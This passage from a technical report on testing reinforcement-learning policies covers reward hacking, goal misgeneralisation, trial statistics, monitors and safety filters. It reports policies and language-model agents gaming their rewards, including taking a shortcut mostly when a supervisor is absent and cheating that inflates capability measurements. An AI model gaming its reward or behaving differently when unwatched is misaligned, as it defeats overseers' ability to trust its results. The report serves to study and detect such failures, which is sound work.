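In one of the traffic tasks, the policy controls cars that join a motorway from a slip road, while the more numerous cars already on the motorway follow a model of human driving. The designers want short commutes, but they reward the policy for high average speed. Small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the motorway a little. Networks above a certain size learned to stop their cars on the slip road. Average speed rose because traffic on the motorway flowed freely, but the average commute became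 much longer because the cars on the slip road were not moving.

Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition. Phase transitions limit what testers can learn from a trend. A team that extrapolated from good results on three small networks to a larger one would have missed the change.

A policy can become more capable without a larger network. In the traffic environment, letting the policy choose its acceleration more finely left its reward roughly constant but worsened the true result. In the pandemic simulation, testing more of the population gave the policy better information, but the true result tended to fall slightly. In Riverraid, longer training first improved both the reward and the true result, then worsened the true result. The Riverraid reward penalised jerky movement too little. Pan and colleagues list a reward that gives too little weight to movement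 among the four harmless ones, apparently because the list reflects network size. A reward that looks harmless when one of these factors changes can still fail when another does.

A stronger policy may therefore fail a test that a weaker one passed. For the delivery vehicle, a policy could be stronger because it has a larger network, more precise wheel commands, better range sensors or more training episodes. Doubling the amount of training is sensible when a policy hasn't learned enough, but it is also a reason to repeat every test for reward exploitation.

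A reward function can be unsafe even if it usually agrees with the true objective. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two over 30 episodes per policy. It was positive in most cases, including cases where the true objective fell, and it was lower for trained policies than for the same policies early in training. A team that measures correlation on an early policy can therefore be reassured by results from situations that a later policy will avoid.

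The results depend on what the researchers chose as the true objective. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they take the patient's expected costs as the objective, but many doctors would choose the lower risk. A safety team can avoid this dispute over objectives only by setting its requirements before it sees the policy.

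When testers can't measure the true objective often enough, they might compare a new policy with a trusted older one and look for unusual behaviour. Pan and colleagues tried this on 74 policies, 38 of which they had labelled problematic. Their detectors measured how differently the two policies would act in the same situations. A score of 50% is equivalent to guessing, and 100% means the detector separates good policies from bad ones perfectly. The best score on any task was 88.9%, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. A large difference from the old policy is therefore a reason to investigate, but a small difference is only weak evidence that the new policy isn't exploiting its reward.

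### When a reward cannot be exploited

Since these failures are hard to predict, it would help to know which reward functions rule them out altogether. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, answer this question mathematically. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the true reward and J₂ its expected return under the written one. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

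J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, switching from π′ to π looks like an improvement but makes things worse. If no two such policies exist, the pair of reward functions is unhackable.

The condition for a written reward to be unhackable is strict. Across all possible policies, including those that choose actions at random, the written reward must rank every policy in the same order as the true reward, or one of the two rewards must rate all policies as equally good. The second case is useless because a reward that rates all policies equally gives no basis for learning. The STARC distance between two reward functions is zero when they rank all policies in the same order.

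Whether a flawed reward is safe can depend on whether the policy makes random choices. For example, a cleaning robot's owner might value a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each, while the written reward counts only the attic and bedroom. Skalse and colleagues show that this omission is safe if the robot chooses which rooms to clean without any randomness, because it can never increase its reward by leaving the owner worse off.

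The robot may also choose its actions at random. One policy always cleans only the kitchen, which is worth 1 point to the owner and 0 under the written reward. Another cleans the attic one day in ten and otherwise does nothing, which is worth 0.1 under both. The second policy therefore scores higher under the written reward, although the owner prefers the first. One can make any good behaviour rare enough that the two rankings disagree. Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if one considers only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that rarely act at random.

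A reward counts as hackable if some change of policy could exploit it, even one that training may never make, so the result is less alarming than it first appears. The definition also counts harmless disagreements, such as when the written reward undervalues an excellent policy that training would never have found. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. Their proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions, which the delivery vehicle doesn't have.

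In an assurance case, a team can claim that the reward ranks its trained policies correctly, but it should not promise that no policy could exploit the reward. Ten trained policies form 45 pairs, and developers can check whether the policy with the higher return in each pair also does better on the requirements. Each pair in which it does worse is an example of exploitation that training could reward.

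### Comparing the policy with a reference episode

When a policy fails a requirement, the team needs to know whether to rewrite the reward, train for longer or widen the training conditions. A reference episode can help it decide. This is an episode in the same layout that meets the requirements better than the policy's own. A conventional route planner or a person steering the vehicle with a joystick could produce one. Testers then score both episodes with the training reward.

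| Where the policy fails | What testers find | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| In training conditions | The reference earns less reward than the policy | The reward function |
| In training conditions | The reference earns more reward than the policy | Training: too little experience, or an unlucky seed |
| Only in new conditions | The policy blunders | Policy brittleness |
| Only in new conditions | The policy competently does the wrong thing | Goal misgeneralisation |

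*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives figures for one of the gridworlds that illustrate a faulty reward. A box blocks the way to the goal. An agent that pushes the box straight down reaches the goal sooner but leaves the box in a corner, where nobody can move it again. This route gets a reward of 45 and a hidden score of 35. The careful route, which pushes the box sideways, gets 43 on both. Because the better behavior gets 2 points less reward, the agent that pushes the box into the corner is doing what it was rewarded for, and more training would only make it do so more reliably.

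In a training failure, by contrast, the reward function gives the better episode a higher return, but the policy hasn't learned to achieve it. Suppose the delivery vehicle starts 3 metres from its goal, circles, and runs out of energy 2 metres away without touching a zone, for a return of 1.0. A person steers it to the goal in the same layout, also without touching a zone, and earns 3.0. Retraining with other seeds then shows whether the first seed was unlucky. If the policies from all the seeds circle, the developers should try a larger training budget.

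A reference also helps decide how bad a result must be before it counts as exploitation. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. The written reward must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs if a policy trained on the written reward achieves less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this is less strict than the definition by Skalse and colleagues. A delivery team could use a simple hand-programmed controller as the base policy. But a policy can exploit its reward and still beat a poor controller, so SR1 to SR3 must remain the pass limits.

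### Moving the coin

The last two rows of the table concern policies that behave well in training and fail elsewhere. Leike and colleagues give an example of plain brittleness. After their agents learned to cross a bridge over a lake of lava, the researchers moved the bridge by one cell, and average returns fell to −72.5 and −78.5. The agents ran straight into the lava or bumped against the same wall for the whole episode, which served no recognisable goal.

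*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the other kind of failure in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and pits, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

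The reward function was correct throughout, since it rewarded only getting the coin. But in every training level, going right earned the same reward as getting the coin and was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from reward misspecification, where a policy exploits its reward and scores highly on it. A policy with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the training reward once conditions change.

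To run such a test, the team lists whatever always accompanied the goal in training, separates it from the goal, and records where the policy goes. Suppose the delivery vehicle had some training on a real floor, where the goal marker always stood beside a loading dock. Testers would move the marker across the room. If the vehicle drives smoothly to the dock, it has learned the wrong goal. If it spins, crashes or stops in scattered places, it is brittle.

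The vehicle will sometimes reach the marker by accident, so the test needs a baseline. Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible and counted how often the agent would have hit it anyway. Even agents trained with the coin always at the far right reached the visible coin somewhat more often than this, so they hadn't ignored it completely. Testers could likewise switch off the marker and count how often the vehicle passes the spot. If it reaches the moved marker on 12% of missions and passes the same spot on 11% with the marker off, the marker hardly affects where it goes.

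Langosco and colleagues also distinguish the two failures formally, by testing whether the policy's path is better predicted by the pursuit of some goal or by an arbitrary rule that links positions to moves. In a small gridworld, this method gave a probability of over 99.9% that a policy heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed. For a policy that had memorised a route and then got stuck, the probability was about 7%. The calculation becomes impractical in large environments, so for a vehicle, testers would have to use a map of where the failed missions ended instead.

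Inspecting the policy's internals can make the diagnosis more precise. In CoinRun, the critic, the network that estimates future reward, gave high values to the end of the level, and its values did not discernibly differ between images with and without a coin. DDPG also trains a critic, so testers could compare the values it gives the delivery vehicle's position when the goal is nearby and when it is far away. Lam and colleagues used a related check on a game-playing agent that plans ahead. They wrote rules that its predictions should never break, such as not predicting a win after its base has been destroyed, and searched its plans for violations.

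But the critic's values don't always match the goal the policy pursues. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable, the critic still assigned its highest values to positions just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall in all 114 cases. A critic that assigns high value to the intended goal is therefore weak evidence that the policy pursues that goal.

The usual remedy is more varied training, though the amount needed differs between tasks. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a fairly large region before the agent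 stopped using the cheese's location as a guide. The delivery vehicle's fully random layouts make this fault less likely, but a real warehouse's layout would not change for every mission.

### Where the diagnosis fails

A comparison with a reference can lead the team to blame the wrong part of the system. This probably happens most often when both the training and the reward are at fault. Suppose the only way to a goal 3 metres away leads through unsafe zones. A reference that spends 15 timesteps in them earns 1.5 points and a circling vehicle earns 1.0, so the reward ranks those two episodes correctly. But a vehicle that stopped half a metre short of the goal, just outside the zones, would earn 2.5 points and fail SR1. Better training would teach the policy to stop there, so the team has to repeat the comparison after every improvement in training.

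Testers also have to use the discount factor from training when they compare returns. Suppose the reward function includes a bonus of 10 points for arriving. A safe route of 3 metres takes 200 timesteps and earns 13 points. A faster one takes 89 timesteps, spends 25 of them in unsafe zones and earns 10.5. The safe route has the higher total, but with γ = 0.99 it is worth only about 2.7 points and the fast one about 4.5, because the safe route's bonus arrives so late. Training optimises the discounted return, so the policy will learn the fast route. A team that compared the undiscounted totals would wrongly conclude that the policy needs more training.

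The person with the joystick may have too much information for a fair comparison, because they can see the whole floor while the policy has only 48 range readings. If no policy with those sensors could match the reference, the remedy is a better sensor or a narrower operating domain. An episode can also turn out well by luck, so testers should compare averages over many runs when chance affects the result.

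A simulator error can look like a reward error. For example, if the simulator fails to register a collision at the obstacle's edge, the policy's route can earn more than a careful one. This result matches the first row of the table, which indicates a reward error, but the simulator is what needs fixing. Testers could detect the missed collision by replaying the episode and comparing the recorded collisions with the vehicle's positions.

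Reward errors can also go unnoticed until conditions change. The delivery vehicle's reward formula doesn't account for a second obstacle, so driving into one may earn the same 3.0 points as a reference that goes round it. If the scores tie, the reward can't distinguish a crash from a delivery, so testers should score references in new conditions too before concluding that the policy is brittle.

A reference is limited by the requirements used to choose it. No requirement would have failed for the reversing vehicle that Imrie and colleagues describe, so nobody would look for a better episode.

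### Evidence from language-model agents

Much of the recent evidence on reward exploitation comes from language models that act as agents, for instance by writing and running programs. Developers train many of these models with RL, often by rewarding code that passes automated tests. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes reward hacking by leading models in coding tasks as well documented.

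Hidden measures also reveal reward exploitation in language-model agents. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests these agents in the gridworlds over five seeds. In the box world, they averaged 32.3 points of reward but only 22.8 on the hidden measure. If the penalty for a cornered box is still 10 points, they left the box in a corner in about 95% of episodes. In the absent-supervisor world, they averaged 25.8 points of reward and 12.3 on the hidden measure. If the penalty is still 30 points and the supervisor is away half the time, that gap corresponds to taking the shortcut in about 90% of unsupervised episodes.

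The same agents did well in the boat race, scoring about 48 on the hidden measure, where a shuttling boat would have scored near zero. They also did well in a world where a corridor contains a tile that may switch the agent off, and a button disables the tile. There they averaged −1.6 points of reward but 41.3 on the hidden measure, which counts only episodes without an interruption. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, the safe route scores 42 on such episodes and the detour to the button 38, so the agents mostly left the button alone, as desired, even though their average reward was low.

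Exploitation can also distort measurements of what a system can do. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR put the figure at 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. A team testing a vehicle faces a smaller version of this choice whenever a mission succeeds in a way no one intended, and it should decide before the tests whether such missions count as successes.

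Three practices from testing coding agents also apply to physical systems: keeping the measure separate from the reward, deciding in advance what counts as cheating, and repeating the tests when the system becomes more capable. The rates of exploitation don't apply, because a coding agent may be able to read or edit the tests that score it, while a policy that receives 48 range readings and sets two wheel speeds can't access its scoring program. Such a policy can instead exploit the simulator's physics, gaps in the reward formula and the limits of its sensors. A separate measure is also easier to add for software, where testers can run more tests, than on a warehouse floor, where someone has to install and calibrate cameras.

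AISI is also concerned that when developers find an exploit, they usually repair the training task that allowed it and train again, which may leave the exploits that are harder to notice. A vehicle team that corrects one term of its reward function after each failed test runs the same risk, so it should search for failures again after every repair.

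## How many test episodes does a safety claim need?

A run of random trials without a collision makes a high collision rate implausible, but it doesn't show that the delivery vehicle never collides. The number of trials determines how low a collision rate the team can claim.

### Counting trials without a failure

If a policy fails on a proportion p of missions and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, this chance must be at most 5%:

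(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For the 10% limit in SR3, the formula gives 28.4, so the team needs 29 trials without a collision. When p is small, the required number of trials is close to 3/p.

| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure | Time with no failure, at 30 seconds per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 15 minutes |
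| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 25 hours |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | 2.8 years |

Here, 95% confidence means that a policy whose failure rate is at or above the claimed limit would pass at most 5% of the time, not that 95% of passing policies are safe. If a team tested 100 vehicles that all collided on 10% of their missions, about five would pass the 29-trial test.

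When some trials fail, the team can use the Clopper-Pearson bound. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, build it into a procedure for accepting or rejecting policies from vendors who don't reveal how the policies work. For k failures in N trials, the bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

p_max = B₀.₉₅(k + 1, N − k),

where B₀.₉₅ is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with those two parameters. The team accepts the policy if p_max is no higher than its limit. A common shortcut adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, but it breaks down near 0% and 100%. After 29 trials without a failure, it gives an interval from 0 to 0.

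The team has to fix the number of trials in advance. Suppose it plans 29, sees one collision, and runs 17 more because 46 trials with one collision would also be enough. A vehicle with a 10% collision rate would pass this two-stage test 7.2% of the time, not 5%. Teams that want to look at results as they arrive can use anytime-valid bounds, which remain correct however often the team checks them but need somewhat more trials. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), a paper on software reliability, takes this approach.

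The same paper estimates that a claim of one failure in a billion runs needs roughly three billion runs without a failure. Its method reduces that number by having testers first prove that most inputs can't cause a failure. If the remaining inputs make up a fraction w of normal use and fail at a rate p_R, the overall failure rate is w × p_R. If the proof covers all but one in 1,000 inputs in normal use, testers would need about three million runs without a failure on the remaining inputs.

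### When trials are not independent or realistic

These numbers are valid only if the trials are independent and come from the same mix of situations as real missions. Suppose testers build 20 warehouse layouts and run 50 trials in each. If results within a layout have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 trials give only as much information as about 170 independent trials, because 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 170.

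To keep trials independent, GS and colleagues reset the simulator before each episode and draw a new starting state and new noise. The reset also removes anything that would carry over between real missions, such as a sensor misalignment that grows with each small knock.

A test record can support a weaker safety claim when the effects of one attempt carry over to the next. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task with several steps. In its example, the task has four steps, and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports, with 97.5% confidence, the claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at single steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record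 supports the same claim for only ten attempts. A vehicle whose sensor drifts a little with every knock is closer to the second case, although the simulator treats every mission as a new start.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also point out that testing from prepared starting points doesn't show whether the results carry over to real use. A delivery vehicle that testers place 25 cm from the obstacle may have a different speed or heading from one that drives there by itself.

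The claim should also state how many missions it covers. A collision rate of 1 in 1,000 per mission means a 63% chance of at least one collision in 1,000 missions.

Testing under many conditions makes a lucky pass more likely. GS and colleagues test each policy at a grid of sensor and motor noise levels, and the levels at which it passes form its certified operating domain. With 25 noise levels and 29 trials at each, a policy that fails 10% of the time everywhere would pass at about one level by chance. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% chance of a false pass by 25, which raises the required number of failure-free trials from 29 to 59 per level.

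### What the delivery vehicle's trials established

The table gives 95% intervals for the success and collision rates that Imrie and colleagues report. The SR1 intervals use the normal approximation, which is adequate for rates near 60%. The SR3 intervals use Clopper-Pearson and assume 76 collisions in the internal tests, the count closest to the printed rate of 7.56%.

| Requirement | Trials | Observed rate | 95% interval | Conclusion |
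|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR1: at least 60% reach the goal | Internal (1,000) | 60.2% | 57.2% to 63.2% | Undecided |
| SR1 | General verification (500) | 60.8% | 56.5% to 65.1% | Undecided |
| SR1 | Near the obstacle (250) | 57.6% | 51.5% to 63.7% | Undecided |
| SR3: at most 10% collide | Internal (1,000) | 7.6% | 6.0% to 9.4% | Met |
| SR3 | General verification (500) | 5.4% | 3.6% to 7.8% | Met |
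| SR3 | Near the obstacle (250) | 7.6% | 4.6% to 11.6% | Undecided |

None of the trials show that the vehicle meets SR1. For an observed rate of 60.2%, the one-sided 95% lower bound reaches 60% only after

n = (1.645 / 0.002)² × 0.602 × 0.398 ≈ 162,000 trials.

A better-trained vehicle would need far fewer trials. If its true success rate were 65%, roughly 580 trials would give an 80% chance of demonstrating SR1, and at 75%, about 60 trials would give the same chance.

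Imrie and colleagues conclude from the 57.6% success rate that the vehicle can't satisfy SR1 near the obstacle, but 250 trials aren't enough to establish that. A vehicle with a true success rate of exactly 60% would score this low or lower about 24% of the time. The tested vehicle still shouldn't pass, because an assurance case has to show that it meets the requirement. For the same reason, it shouldn't pass on collisions near the obstacle, where the observed rate of 7.6% looks acceptable but the true rate could be above 10%.

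Missions in the internal tests averaged 15.94 timesteps, but up to three quarters of them could still have exceeded SR2's limit of 20. Near the obstacle, the average was 23.48, so at least one mission must have exceeded the limit, which is a violation whatever the sample size. If a retrained vehicle completed 1,000 missions without exceeding the limit, the team could claim a violation rate below 0.3%, but no number of random trials can show that a violation will never happen.

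Even a requirement on the average would be harder to demonstrate than it looks. For averages, GS and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the range of possible results. If each result lies between a and b, the 95% upper bound on the true average is

observed average + (b − a) √(ln(20) / 2N).

A mission can spend between 0 and 250 timesteps in unsafe zones, so 1,000 trials with an average of 15.94 give an upper bound of 25.6. Lowering the bound to 20 would take about 5,700 trials with the same average. The team could probably run fewer if it recorded how much the missions vary.

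Reporting safety and success separately can also hide a useless policy, because a vehicle that ends every mission immediately never collides. GS and colleagues therefore count an episode as a failure if it misses the goal or breaks a safety limit, and they bound the combined failure rate. About 39% of the delivery vehicle's missions never reach the goal, so its combined rate would be at least that high.

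### How choosing the best policy inflates its score

AMLAS-RL allows developers to train several policies and keep the one that does best in internal tests. On average, the selected policy's score is higher than its true success rate. Suppose ten policies all have a true success rate of 58%, and developers run each 1,000 times. The standard error of each measured rate is about 1.6 percentage points. The highest of ten normally distributed results is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the highest measured rate is about 60.4% on average. There is about a 67% chance that at least one policy's measured rate reaches 60%, although none meets SR1.

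In 1,000 fresh trials, the chosen policy would average 58% again and have only about an 11% chance of reaching 60%. This is a good reason for an independent team to run new trials and leave the internal results out of its calculation. Imrie and colleagues don't report how many policies the developers compared, so readers can't work out how much of the 60.2% is luck.

Independent trials can also become part of policy selection. If developers respond to each failed verification by submitting their next-best policy, one will eventually pass by chance. The verifiers should count these attempts and require stronger evidence after each one.

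### Estimating rare failures with fewer trials

Three million trials are impossible on a real floor and may be too many for a slow simulator. Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test and then corrects for the change. Testers draw disturbances from a harsher distribution q instead of their distribution f in service, and give each failure a weight according to how much less likely it would be in service:

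P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ F(xᵢ) f(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where F(xᵢ) is 1 if the policy fails under disturbance xᵢ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the delivery vehicle crashes whenever its range sensors read more than four standard deviations too long. If the errors are normally distributed, it crashes on about one mission in 31,600. When testers shift the average error to four standard deviations, half of the trials end in a crash. With 1,000 such trials, testers can estimate the crash rate with a standard error of about 7% of its value. The same precision would take about 7 million ordinary random trials.

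The method can also give a wrong estimate with a small standard error. If the vehicle also crashed when its sensors read four standard deviations too short, the true crash rate would be twice as high. The shifted trials would almost never include such an error, so the estimate would miss half of the crashes. Searching for failures first helps testers choose a suitable q, but only for the kinds of failure that the search finds. Testers also need to know f far into its tails, where they usually have the least data. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists the probabilities of rare failures over long episodes as an open challenge.

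### What model checking adds to the trials

Exact calculations in PRISM can't remove the uncertainty that comes from estimating the delivery vehicle's Markov chain from 5,000 trials. The vehicle uses one unit of energy per timestep, so the energy in each state also shows how much time has passed. If the verifiers estimated the transitions by simple counting and didn't round the energy, the chain's probability of being in a given state at a given timestep equals the fraction of trials in which the vehicle was in that state at that timestep.

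The model's success rate of 60.4% would then just be the success rate of those 5,000 trials. Its one-sided 95% lower bound is 59.3%, which is still too low for SR1. For the same reason, a chain built from trials without a collision would give a collision probability of zero, even if the true rate were 1 in 10,000.

The chain can still be used to estimate probabilities that nobody measured directly, such as the chance of success with 100 units of energy left and the obstacle 25 cm away. The simplification matters here because the state doesn't include the distance to the goal. If vehicles close to the goal succeed 90% of the time from this state and distant ones 30%, the chain assigns them all the same probability. Verifiers can check such an estimate by running new trials from that state at several distances from the goal.

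The formulas also need checking. They appear to swap the codes for a collision and an arrival. The formula for unsafe zones also adds up time until the vehicle reaches one particular code. Under PRISM's usual rules, this total is infinite if some missions never reach that code, and many missions end when the energy runs out instead. The published result is 17.52 timesteps, so the verifiers probably didn't run the printed formula. They could check the figure by averaging the 5,000 trials.

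Model checking adds more when the model comes from a design instead of sampled trials. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. A supervising controller follows fixed rules. Above one radiation threshold the robot slows down, and above a higher one it stops and waits for recovery. Engineers can write these rules into a model without estimating them. The model still contains assumptions about the surroundings, so the framework includes monitors that check these assumptions during operation and reopen the affected part of the assurance case if an assumption fails.

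### Verifying the neural network itself

Neural-network verification can cover every input in a chosen range without sampling. Marzari and colleagues define the basic problem in terms of a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of unsafe outputs Y. The policy violates the property if f(x) is in Y for at least one x in X. For the delivery vehicle, X could contain all readings with an obstacle 15 to 20 cm straight ahead and sensor errors of up to 4 cm. Y could contain every pair of wheel speeds that drives the vehicle forwards at more than half speed.

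Some tools search for an input that violates the property. If they find one, developers get a concrete example to study. But the problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the search time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Other tools calculate upper and lower bounds on the outputs, layer by layer. This is faster, but the bounds are often too wide. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two terms as if they could vary independently, although x − x is always 0. If the final bounds include both safe and unsafe outputs, the tool has to divide X into smaller pieces and repeat the calculation, which can again take exponential time.

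It is harder still to find which inputs in X are unsafe, which a team may want to know so that it can train the policy on them. In a comparison reported by Marzari and colleagues, an exact method took 6,352 seconds on a network for vertical aircraft collision avoidance. An approximate method took 0.3 seconds but found only 90.5% of the unsafe region. On a Lunar Lander policy, the approximate methods found between 75% and 77% of the unsafe region. A team can use approximate results to find weaknesses, but it can't assume that the remaining inputs are safe.

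The benchmarks in the survey use plain feedforward networks with discrete actions and check one decision at a time. The delivery vehicle's policy is also a feedforward network, but it has continuous actions, and SR2 depends on what happens over a whole mission. Verifying SR2 would require a model of the vehicle and its surroundings as well as the network, and the calculated bounds grow wider with every timestep. Marzari and colleagues note that this kind of verification has no standard benchmarks. Policies with memory are harder still to verify, because a tool may report a violation from a memory state that no real mission could produce.

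The team also has to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation. It can do this for an obstacle straight ahead, but not for the many decisions that have no known correct answer.

Complete coverage is possible if the task is small and engineers already have the right answer for every situation. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compress large tables of aircraft collision avoidance advice into neural networks. They compare each network with every entry in the original table and store all its mistakes in a smaller table, which overrides the network during flight. In the best designs, the network gets at least 97% of the entries right.

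The guarantee applies only to the points in the original table, not to values between them. An earlier version of the method instead checked 304,000 continuous regions for a reduced problem. Neither approach would work for the delivery vehicle, which has no table of correct decisions.

### Runtime monitors and safety filters

A team can also reduce what it needs to prove about the policy. A runtime monitor watches each mission for signs of danger, and a safety filter, such as a shield, overrides the policy when it chooses a dangerous action. If the policy alone would collide on a proportion p of missions and the monitor misses a proportion m of those, the collision rate falls to p × m, provided every alarm prevents a collision. With an overall limit of 1 collision in 1,000 missions and a monitor that misses 3%, the policy alone could collide on up to one mission in 30 and still meet the limit.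 Showing that would take 89 clean trials instead of 2,995.

But the team also has to show that the monitor misses no more than 3% of dangerous missions, which takes 99 of them with an alarm on every one. If the policy produces one dangerous mission in 30, collecting 99 takes about 3,000 trials. The monitor therefore saves no testing unless the team can deliberately create dangerous missions that resemble the ones that occur in service.

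In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) built a monitor that groups situations by the policy's estimates of future reward, as their search method STARLA does. The monitor records which groups the policy has visited so far in the episode. A random forest (a combination of many decision trees) uses this record to estimate the probability of a safety violation. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of a 95% interval around the estimate reaches 50%. The team tested it on 1,000 episodes of each of three tasks.

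| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms, as a share of safe episodes | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 99 of 99 | 1% | 104.5 timesteps |
| Mountain Car | 132 of 132 | 0.2% | 74 timesteps |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 4.8% | 3 timesteps |

The monitor's perfect score in Cart Pole is just enough to support a claim that it misses less than 3% of violations. On the highway, it missed almost a third, and 46 of its 86 alarms were false. Some warnings came only one timestep before the collision. The researchers let every episode continue after the alarm, so the results measure how well the monitor predicts accidents, not how many a safety filter could have prevented.

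The monitor also has to learn from failures. Its training data for Cart Pole included 215 unsafe episodes out of 2,200. A policy that fails once in 1,000 missions would need about 215,000 missions to produce as many. Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest taking unsafe episodes from late in the policy's training instead, but they have not yet tested this.

When the policy reaches a group of situations absent from the monitor's training data, the monitor ignores that group. This worked in the experiments because such groups were rare, but a vehicle in an unfamiliar warehouse might meet them constantly. The paper suggests stopping the system instead, which is safer if the stop itself creates no hazard. The method also works only with discrete actions, so the delivery vehicle's team would have to divide the wheel speeds into steps.

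A monitor and a policy can fail for the same reason. If dust on a sensor hides the obstacle, the policy's reward estimates may look normal and the monitor may not raise an alarm. The team would underestimate m if it tested only with clean sensors. A separate bumper switch or ceiling camera would be less likely to fail at the same time.

Safety filters can also cause failures. Suppose a filter stops the delivery vehicle's wheels whenever the obstacle is less than 15 cm away. If the policy keeps trying to drive forwards, the vehicle will stand still until its energy runs out, so the filter will have prevented a collision but caused a failure under SR1. Similarly, if every false alarm ended the mission, the highway monitor's false alarm rate of 4.8% would reduce a success rate of 60.8% to about 58%.

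Stopping can create a hazard. The robot in the nuclear store stops where the radiation is above the higher threshold and ignores its operators' commands, so somebody may have to retrieve it from a dangerous place. The delivery vehicle's operators face a similar but milder risk whenever they go out to recover it. Before relying on a monitor or filter, the team should repeat the trials with it switched on, including faults in any sensors it shares with the policy, and check all three requirements again.

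## What happened when such tests were used on engineered systems?

Few teams have published results from using these tests on machines that people intended to build or fly. The best documented cases are a simulated high-speed aircraft, a simulated delivery drone, a model car in a laboratory and a modified F-16 fighter jet. All four were research projects or test programmes, not systems in regular service.

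### An aircraft with a narrow safe range

The aircraft that Raz and colleagues tested starts its emergency descent at 3 km per second and has to reach level flight as quickly as possible. Once per second, the policy sets the angle of attack (the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air) to at most 20 degrees either way. The reward depends on the distance to the target and the flight path angle (how steeply the aircraft climbs or dives). The team tried 64 combinations of training settings for 200,000 steps each, then trained the policy for 500,000 episodes with random starting conditions.

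One test varied the starting conditions by up to 30%, so the starting altitude ranged from 21 to 39 km. The aircraft didn't reach its target from the higher altitudes. The 5% limit from the team's Latin hypercube test corresponds to starting altitudes of about 28.5 to 31.5 km. That test used batches of 50 samples, and even 50 successes out of 50 can only rule out failure rates above about 6%.

Raz and colleagues don't state the range of altitudes used in training, which makes the failures in the 30% test hard to diagnose. If training included starts at 39 km, the policy had failed to learn part of its task, and more training might help. If all the training starts were well below that, the failures show that the policy was brittle.

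The team also used SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributes to a decision. Over 1,000 descents, altitude and speed influenced the commanded angle most, while time and flight path angle influenced it least. The low influence of flight path angle is odd, because the aircraft has to finish in level flight and the reward depends on that angle. The policy may be able to infer the angle from its other inputs. Testers could check this by starting the aircraft at a normal altitude and speed but in an unusually steep dive.

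Finally, the team compared the policy's descent with one that a separate program had calculated from the equations of motion, and the two were similar. This is a partial test for reward misspecification, because the program minimised descent time directly, without using the reward. The team could also have used the program to check whether any policy could descend safely from 39 km, but doesn't report doing so.

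Raz and colleagues report no retraining after the failures. They suggest using the measured limits to set operating requirements for the policy and the lower-level controls that carry out its commands. They published these results as presentation slides.

### A drone in the wind

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, arrange the development of an RL component along the V-model in seven steps:

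1. Set the requirements.
2. Choose an algorithm and build the simulation.
3. Write the reward function, the cost function and the safety requirements.
4. Train the policy.
5. Evaluate and validate it.
6. Compare the candidates and qualify one.
7. Integrate it into the system and use it.

Teams go through the process for every candidate algorithm, and experience in use leads to new requirements.

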